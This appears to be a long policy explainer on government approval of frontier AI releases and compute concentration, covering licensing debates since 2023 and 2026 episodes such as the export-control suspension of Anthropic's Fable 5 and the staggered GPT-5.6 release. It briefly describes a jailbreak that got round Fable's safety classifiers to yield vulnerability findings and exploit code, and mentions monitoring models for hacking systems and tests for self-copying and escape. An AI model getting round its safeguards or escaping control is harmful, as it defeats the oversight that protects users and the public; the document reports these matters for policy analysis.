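# Political approval and compute concentration: who will shape and control the most capable AI

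## What are the two concerns, and where did they come from?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These are general-purpose programs that write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Building one takes so much computing power that few organisations can pay for it, and governments increasingly want a say in what happens to the finished model. Two concerns about power have grown out of this, and people often raise them together.

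The approval claim is that the public will get the most capable AI only in a form that politicians or regulators have approved. This would be false if a company could release a leading model over a government's objection, or if equally good models circulated that no official had looked at. The concentration claim is that the few firms able to buy the most computing power will hold the most capable AI. This would be false if someone with far less computing power could build or copy a model just as good, or if rivals caught up so fast that the lead was worth little. Both claims can be true at once, and each can be partly true.

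### Models, compute and weights

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) explains that the numbers start out random, and the developer runs huge amounts of data through the model until the numbers settle into values that make it useful. This stage is called training, and the finished numbers are the model's weights. Inference means running the finished model each time someone asks it for something. Compute is the computing power used for training or inference, counted in arithmetic operations or in equivalents of a standard chip.

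Inference can be a tighter limit than training, because a firm may have enough compute to make a model but too little to serve everyone who wants it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that his company was so short of chips that it would be better off if people used its products less, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Some writers include danger in the definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary a good deal, but here it means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual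 work. The stakes in this debate seem so high to the people in it because whoever controlled such a system would control something close to an unlimited supply of skilled labour.

Developers release models in two main ways. In a closed release, the company keeps the weights on machines it controls and offers the public a service, such as a chatbot, which it can alter, restrict or withdraw at any time. In an open release, it publishes the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The company cannot recall them afterward. A government can therefore influence a closed model by pressing the company at any point in the model's life, but its chance to influence an open-weight model comes almost entirely before publication.

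The phrase "the firms with the most compute" is also ambiguous, because a company can own chips and data centres or rent them, and neither is the same as controlling the resulting model. Smith gives the example of Microsoft and OpenAI in early 2024. Microsoft supplied the hardware on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT, and OpenAI developed and deployed the model. The owner of the hardware still has leverage over the company renting it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who testified beside Altman, described OpenAI as "largely beholden to Microsoft". The concentration claim could therefore be true of data centres but not of models, or the other way round.

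### What approval can affect

Government approval can affect four separate things. Officials can decide whether a company may release a model and when, for instance only after some weeks of testing. They can influence who gets it, by arranging for banks or security agencies to have it before the public. They can also set rules on what the model says and refuses to do. Influence over one of these does not automatically bring influence over the others. For example, a government that can delay every release by a month has real power over timing but may have none over how a model treats political topics.

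A government can also influence a release without a formal veto. In July 2026, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before going ahead with a release (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Smillie does not say what the changes were.

Legal controls also differ in when they apply. Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission first, as a drug company does before it sells a new medicine. Under liability, a developer can go ahead without permission but must pay if it is legally responsible for harm its product causes. A regulator's fines also come after the fact. Requiring permission in advance can prevent a disaster that no court award would undo, but it also delays harmless models and requires giving somebody the power to refuse. Most of the argument since 2023 has been about who should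 hold that power.

### The call for licences

Altman spoke at the Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write if they were in charge. Altman first proposed a federal body that would require developers to have a licence for any work beyond a set level of capability, and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. He also proposed safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts.

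Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to draw the line would be a compute threshold, which officials would have to adjust as methods improved. He preferred a capability threshold, which would be harder to write but more accurate, and suggested that it cover models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. Smaller companies, academic researchers and open-source projects would stay below it. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for what might come as the field headed towards AGI, not for the models of the day.

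Senator Cory Booker raised concentration at the hearing. Altman accepted that only a few companies would be able to train true frontier models, because of the resources required. He saw "benefits and danger" in that, and the benefit he named was that a small number of firms is easier to watch. He also said that the bounds on what AI systems will do should be set "by society as a whole, by governments as a whole", which would give governments a role in content as well as in safety.

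Others in the room saw the risk. Marcus supported a licensing agency, but warned of "technocracy combined with oligarchy" and of regulatory capture, in which a regulator bends its rules to suit the firms it regulates. He worried that the burden of compliance might keep out small competitors and achieve little else. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules on particular uses of AI and doubted that a new agency was needed. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed that Congress instead let injured people sue. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade. Hawley seems to have changed his mind, at least for a while, because Smith records that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal later proposed a framework that included licences for advanced models.

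Anderljung and colleagues set out the idea most carefully, in July 2023. The 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation might fail for frontier models. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Second, developers cannot reliably stop users from misusing a model once it is in wide use. Third, models spread quickly through theft, leaks, copying or open release. They reasoned that if fines would come too late, a government could require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one.

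The development licence is the more contentious of the two because it covers a company's research. They defended it by arguing that a model can do damage before any public release, because thieves may take the weights and companies use models internally while still testing them. They pointed to experimental aircraft, which need special certification even for test flights, and to the US rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

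They thought licences would suit only the highest-risk activities and could be excessive for the models of 2023. They also conceded that regulation can increase the power of incumbents even when the regulator is competent. They suggested subsidies for small developers, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and waiting periods before officials can join the companies they regulated.

### Howard's reply

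Jeremy Howard is an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai. He had already argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. He then reviewed the licensing paper, deliberately taking the role of critic. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), the resulting paper, was published on 10 July 2023 and argues that licensing would create the very danger its supporters fear.

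Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee its users will do no harm with it. The only way to make it "safe" is to give people a narrow service instead of the model itself. But the company's own staff, and anyone else who gets hold of the weights, still have the full version. They can retrain it for new purposes, study its workings and use it to build its successor faster. If AI becomes very powerful, Howard reasons, this gap in access will become a gap in political power. People who want power will try to get the weights by bribery, blackmail or theft, or will seek jobs in the companies and government departments that control them. Licensing widens the gap because newcomers need permission to match the state of the art, and the board that decides whether to grant it would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

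That last step raises both concerns, because a single institution would reduce the number of developers and give officials control over those that remained.

Howard wanted governments to regulate uses instead: liability for harm, checks on AI in high-risk settings such as medicine, disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and better protection of that infrastructure. He also wanted capable open-source models, so that defenders everywhere could study and use them.

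Some of Howard's arguments are weaker than others. He argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But Anderljung and colleagues had already pointed to the risks of stolen weights and internal use, and Howard's own scenario depends on people stealing weights. He also argues that limits on training compute are unenforceable, since volunteers could pool their gaming chips over the internet. If so, a licence could not keep determined outsiders from the frontier for long, and the concentration he fears would mainly affect those who obey the law. He also lists forces that favour large firms, such as Google's data, chips and data centres, but these would remain without a licence.

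Howard's view that there was time to wait relied on a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. His argument about power does not depend on that forecast. He says that if AI progress stalls, the proposed rules would at worst be unnecessary and bring some regulatory capture. In his account, they become dangerous only if AI turns out to be extremely powerful, which is also the case Anderljung and colleagues wanted them for. Both sides agree that licensing can favour incumbents, but they disagree about whether good design can offset this effect and whether the remaining concentration is worse than the misuse that licences might prevent.

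### Andreessen's account

The United States did not adopt the licence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set up reporting requirements and testing programmes, as Smith describes. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and an order of June 2026 on voluntary evaluation expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*. By late 2024, however, a stronger accusation was circulating that officials had already decided to keep AI in a few hands.

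It came from Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and now runs a venture capital firm. Soon after the 2024 election, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan about meetings with the government that spring. According to Inside Analysis's transcript, he said officials told the investors that two or three large companies would do AI under complete government control, and "don't even start startups". He gave a similar account to the journalist Bari Weiss, which the Media Research Center (2026), a conservative advocacy group, quotes at more length. In that account, he said the officials promised to wrap the chosen companies in a "government cocoon", protect them from competition and dictate what they do.

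If that account is accurate, it is the clearest case yet of one policy making both concerns come true. Andreessen was present and told the story consistently, but he was also an interested party, since his business depends on start-ups and he had given at least $4.5 million to political committees supporting Trump, as The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* notes.

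His business partner Ben Horowitz had given a milder version in July 2024. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes him complaining that the White House thought it knew that start-ups would not matter and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. Altman had made much the same forecast to the Senate. Such a forecast falls short of a decision to forbid competition, though a listener could hear it as a threat, particularly from officials who seemed content with it.

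Altman denied the stronger version. According to TechCrunch, he said he had been in a room with administration officials and other companies and had never heard a plan to let only a few firms build AI and make them obey. His denial covers only meetings he attended, and OpenAI would presumably have been among the favoured firms. Without a document or a second witness to the order itself, Andreessen's account is best read as evidence that some officials expected a concentrated industry and were comfortable with it, but it does not establish that they planned to create one.

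In May 2025, Altman told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) observed that this was far from the licensing agency he had supported two years earlier. The underlying problem remained. An agency strong enough to restrain the largest AI companies would also be strong enough to choose among them and tell them what to build, and politicians could easily pressure a small group of approved firms. Without such an agency, the decisions fall to whoever can buy the most compute. This raises the question of whether either politicians or firms can be restrained without giving the other control of AI.

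## Does a frontier model now need government permission before release?

No federal law requires an American company to get permission before releasing an AI model. But in the summer of 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take its most powerful models offline three days after launch, and OpenAI delayed its next model by about two weeks at officials' request. The administration calls its arrangements voluntary, while critics say they amount to licensing. Which description is more accurate depends a good deal on the order of events, which began when a company chose to restrict one of its own models.

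### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. To give defenders a head start, it gave access to large companies and software foundations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It did not plan to offer the model to the public. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models before long.

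By the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials told the company that they disagreed, an unnamed administration official said in Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The article also cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials feared Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more users without hampering the government's own use of the model. Anthropic said that compute "is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). There were also security worries, which had some basis because a small group of unauthorised people had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

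If the Journal's account is right, the first known government objection to wider access was at least partly about who got priority access to scarce compute, which is a different concern from protecting the public from a dangerous tool.

On 2 June, about five weeks after the objection, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, roughly twice the number it had proposed in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the US government among those it had worked with closely in the preceding weeks, but does not mention the earlier disagreement or how the two sides settled it. Officials seem to have had no formal order behind their April objection, but they still had influence over the timing.

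### The order Trump nearly did not sign

Meanwhile, the administration was trying to write down a procedure. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, had signed agreements earlier in the year to examine frontier models before deployment. The White House wanted to build on these agreements with an executive order, which President Trump was due to sign on 21 May.

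Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full text of a leaked draft. Under the draft order, developers would have been able to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, meaning organisations that get a model before the public does. The draft explicitly stated that it did not authorise any licensing requirement.

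The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, with some of the invited executives already in the air, as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, had phoned the president. He reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing regime, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. Others in his coalition wanted stricter rules, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had just urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

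The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft about as mild as a serious response could be. They accepted that a company that took part would ship later than one that did not, and that CAISI might lack the staff for the work, given that developers had recently released six models in three months. They also conceded that helping to choose trusted partners would give officials "a lever to pick winners and losers". But they argued that abandoning the order would not end government involvement. Officials would still get access through back channels, on terms they set case by case, and in an emergency a White House under pressure would improvise.

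### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The main change was a reduction from 90 days to 30.

Section 3 of the order, which appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a procedure for models with strong cyber capabilities:

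1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of what a model can do in cybersecurity, and fix a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is over the threshold, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.
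3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which comes before its public release. People often misread this. The law firm King & Spalding, in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, describes the period as up to 30 days before public release. The order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage, so a developer that followed every step could wait well over 30 days before releasing its model to the public.

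The administration relies on clause 3(c), which bars anyone from construing Section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This promise is narrow because it limits only what Section 3 itself authorises. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority and denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court. An official who wants to stop a release therefore needs authority from outside Section 3, and a company whose release is stopped cannot sue under clause 3(c).

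The order's scope is also narrow. It uses a capability threshold, the kind Altman preferred in 2023, but only for cyber capabilities. Being dangerous in some other way would not make a model covered.

CAISI has no role in the order, although it had been the government's main tester of AI models. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* that officials had also told CAISI to take down an announcement of new testing agreements shortly after it went up. The order gives the central judgement to the NSA, an intelligence agency using secret tests. There are good reasons not to publish the details of a test of hacking ability, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA director applies the same threshold to every company.

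The administration insisted that it was not regulating anyone. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that Trump and his administration "are not in the business of picking winners and losers". In a social media post that King & Spalding quote, the White House denied conducting any oversight of AI models, saying that it would chill free speech and innovation. Lawyers and lobbyists responded cautiously to the order. BGR called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point", while Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stressed how much permanent machinery the order created, whether or not it was voluntary.

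### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, notably classifiers, smaller automated systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look like help with a cyberattack. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat those safeguards.

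At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the letter barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

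The letter gave no details of the security concern, which turned out to stem from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government was concerned that hostile actors could use such a jailbreak to get Mythos-level capabilities out of the public model.

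Anthropic thought this was a misunderstanding. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration. Anthropic also argued that nobody knows how to make a model immune to every jailbreak, and that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

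Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it used for comparison, so others could in principle repeat the test. The comparison is good evidence that this demonstration gave an attacker little new. It is weaker evidence about whether bypassing Fable's safeguards could give an attacker more capability than bypassing a weaker model's, which officials may have feared. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos and that no tester had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour. The government did not set out its evidence in the letter, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

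Anthropic's point about recalls also implies that a government with this power can find grounds to act against any model, if every model on the market has some narrow weakness of this kind. The government's choice of target then matters more than the existence of a flaw. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation, but it does not prove that the Commerce Department acted in bad faith.

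### How the models came back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. In his letter, Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. News reports differ on how long the episode lasted. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and the public went without Fable 5 for 19 days. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its wider group of Mythos partners, especially those abroad.

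Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* quotes via Reuters, lists three commitments Anthropic had to make in return: to look for and address security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". The last commitment extends well beyond the flaw that started the dispute. The Commerce Department also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

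Anthropic described its own commitments in more detail. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give designated officials early access to the model and its safeguards for testing before broad release. It would also assign staff to work with the testers and set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would take account of how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. Anthropic would presumably have scored the Amazon finding low on such a scale, but in June neither companies nor officials had an agreed one.

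Anthropic also changed the product. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but conceded that the classifier would interrupt harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the government's own testers thought so well of the old safeguards, it is hard to see what technical standard the model had failed on 12 June. The department may have had no such standard and simply reacted to an alarming report.

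When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). That statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the administration approves nothing.

### GPT-5.6 and the two-week preview

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the strongest called Sol. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the models first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick discussed the model with Altman on 24 June. A source told Axios that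 Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes the preview as a short-term step taken at the government's request and objects to making it "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. Altman wrote on social media that the company had planned an open launch for that day, so the request apparently delayed public access to the model.

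The government was directly involved in choosing customers. OpenAI said it sent names to the government, which gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that approvals were case by case and the criteria unclear. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to spot threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model.

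Under OpenAI's own rules, Sol had not reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk. In tests on two web browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working one. Washington was not OpenAI's only reason for caution, even if the company would not have chosen this arrangement itself. OpenAI wrote that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing Sol in phases with stronger safeguards.

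CAISI, though not mentioned in the executive order, tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official disputing the term: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that testing and meetings were voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released all three models on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) described the launch as staggered at the government's request. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but it is unclear whether they concerned security tests, customer lists or the model's behaviour, and the importance of the review depends heavily on which.

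### A framework nobody can read

Both episodes took place before the procedure in the executive order existed. The order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August, and the administration reportedly finished the framework early that month but declined to publish it. The best-developed criticism is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration. The framework was still secret in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed some of the questions this left unanswered: which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether a participating developer may still share its model with foreign governments.

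Conner gives the example of an election in which officials could in theory treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee as an outsider, so that one party campaigned with better AI than the other. No published rule would prevent this. Officials could also delay one company's model while letting a competitor's through. There is no evidence that they have done either. The executive order ties early access to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, so favouring one party would be difficult to defend if the public found out.

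Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how the system has worked since. Developers have released several leading models after the framework's completion, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. It is unclear whether the government reviewed each of them, how long any reviews took, or what changes resulted. The lack of a public dispute is little evidence either way, because unless the developer discloses what happened, a launch looks the same from outside whether officials examined the model for a month, approved it in a day or never saw it. Anthropic's June promise of early access covered future models that materially advance national-security capabilities, which is a reason to expect that its later releases were reviewed but does not show that they were.

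Access to the restricted models has widened. Anthropic began in April with roughly 50 partners. On 6 October, it opened an expanded programme with three tiers, through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's new official name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies committed to four layers of control over frontier models. First, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour in training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems it should not touch. An internal team checks that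 those controls work, an independent external auditor checks them again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

None of this involves asking the government for permission. The auditors and internal teams report to the company's own board, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties or means of enforcement. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord also leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. A company could therefore comply fully even if it hired a friendly auditor who gave it a reassuring report.

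The administration has nevertheless stayed involved. On 3 December, members of its AI task force met the companies, and the White House announced deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models, and is to announce how it will introduce controls on models that might enter other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. None of these deadlines makes a release conditional on the result of an audit. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

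### Voluntary, or licensing in practice?

The administration is right that the executive order creates no licence and the accord creates no legal duty. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without a permit, which it could not have done under the scheme Altman proposed in 2023. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic took its models down, so its cooperation was more than a reaction to what happened to its rival. The companies are also not simply opposed to review. In its statement of 12 June, the day it lost its two best models, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, as long as that power rests on a clear and fair process set out in statute.

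Even so, a request is harder to refuse once a government has shown what it can do to a company that refuses. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable from the market voluntarily. It seems likely that those requests came before the letter, since there was nothing left to pull afterward. If so, the closest thing to a test of whether a company could refuse ended with Anthropic's models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a request of its own. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Bove notes that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models at will could have hindered its plans.

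Conner concludes that the system is voluntary "in name only" and that the June shutdown contradicts the executive order. The second claim is too strong, because the Commerce Department acted under export controls, which clause 3(c) does not limit. Whether the courts would accept this use of export controls is a separate question. But the first claim holds in practice, since a company with a model of this kind could launch it without permission, as the order allows, and still have to shut it down by the end of the week.

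Calling this a licence is still slightly misleading, because a licensing agency normally has published criteria, a deadline and some form of appeal. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, speaks of a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, of an "informal" one without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Ball's criticism carries some weight because he is not against early review as such, and had earlier joined Frazier in proposing a period for the government to try out new models before release. He objects to discretion without rules, which is closer to a veto that officials may or may not use.

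The veto has been narrow so far. In the known cases it applied to models with exceptional cyber capabilities, and the delays ran from 13 days for GPT-5.6 to about five weeks for the Mythos expansion, if officials' objection was the cause. Another administration might have done much the same, as Conner himself allows, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. OpenAI was on far better terms with the administration and still had to wait, which also counts against the theory that the whole affair was a vendetta.

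For American models at that level, the claim that release requires government approval was largely true of timing and early access in the summer of 2026. There is much less evidence that it was true of content, since the only change on record is a classifier that makes Fable refuse more cybersecurity requests. Below that level, companies do not appear to need anyone's agreement. This distinction is difficult for developers to rely on because the threshold is classified and set in an unpublished government framework, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it can act without waiting for either.

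## What legal power does a government have to block a model?

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export-control law, which Congress wrote for goods and know-how that leave the country. If that law covers a chatbot's answers, the department can also stop models from any AI company with a foreign customer or employee. Otherwise, Anthropic might have won a court challenge to the order that led it to switch off its two best models.

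### The two grounds for the letter

In a letter of 12 June, Lutnick threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties if it gave any foreign national access to either model without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

This was an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. But nobody had used one to cut off every foreign national in the world.

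Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick cited. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the text of section 4817 in the U.S. Code, the president first runs a process, involving several departments, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The process must take into account what other countries are developing and whether controls would hold back American developers, and it must give the public a chance to comment. The commerce secretary then controls the technologies identified. The section allows interim controls and expressly mentions informing a person that they need a licence.

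So Congress did approve of is-informed letters here, but for technology that has already been through the first stage. In a letter of 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the models had been through it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the action against Anthropic had no interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such letters follow a different process from licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. He may be right about the letters, but his answer does not explain when anyone identified Fable or Mythos as an emerging technology. The department could argue that interim controls exist for cases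 too urgent to wait. That is sensible policy, but it is hard to find support for it in the text of the statute.

The other provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, covers military intelligence and needs no such first stage. The bureau may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use the item for, or divert it to, military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few countries under heavier restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. According to a Reuters report by Freifeld, Lutnick's letter mentioned this risk but not the facts behind it. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern some factual basis.

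The rule still fits Lutnick's order poorly. It defines a military-intelligence "end use" as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of an organisation such as Russia's GRU. The letter did not identify any such use, and it applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian officer. The best defence of its breadth is that Anthropic could not tell its users apart, so the Russian officer could have signed up as a Canadian. But the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company presumably knew. Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos control two weeks later.

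The rule also creates a presumption that the bureau will deny any licence the rule requires, though Anthropic could still apply.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers. Anthropic's customers received only answers, while the model's weights stayed on the company's servers. The government therefore had to show that giving someone an answer, or the ability to ask for one, counts as exporting the model.

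Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), sending an item out of the United States is an export, and so is "releasing" controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, called a deemed export. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a colleague from India on a work visa, the law treats the designs as exported to India. U.S. permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange.

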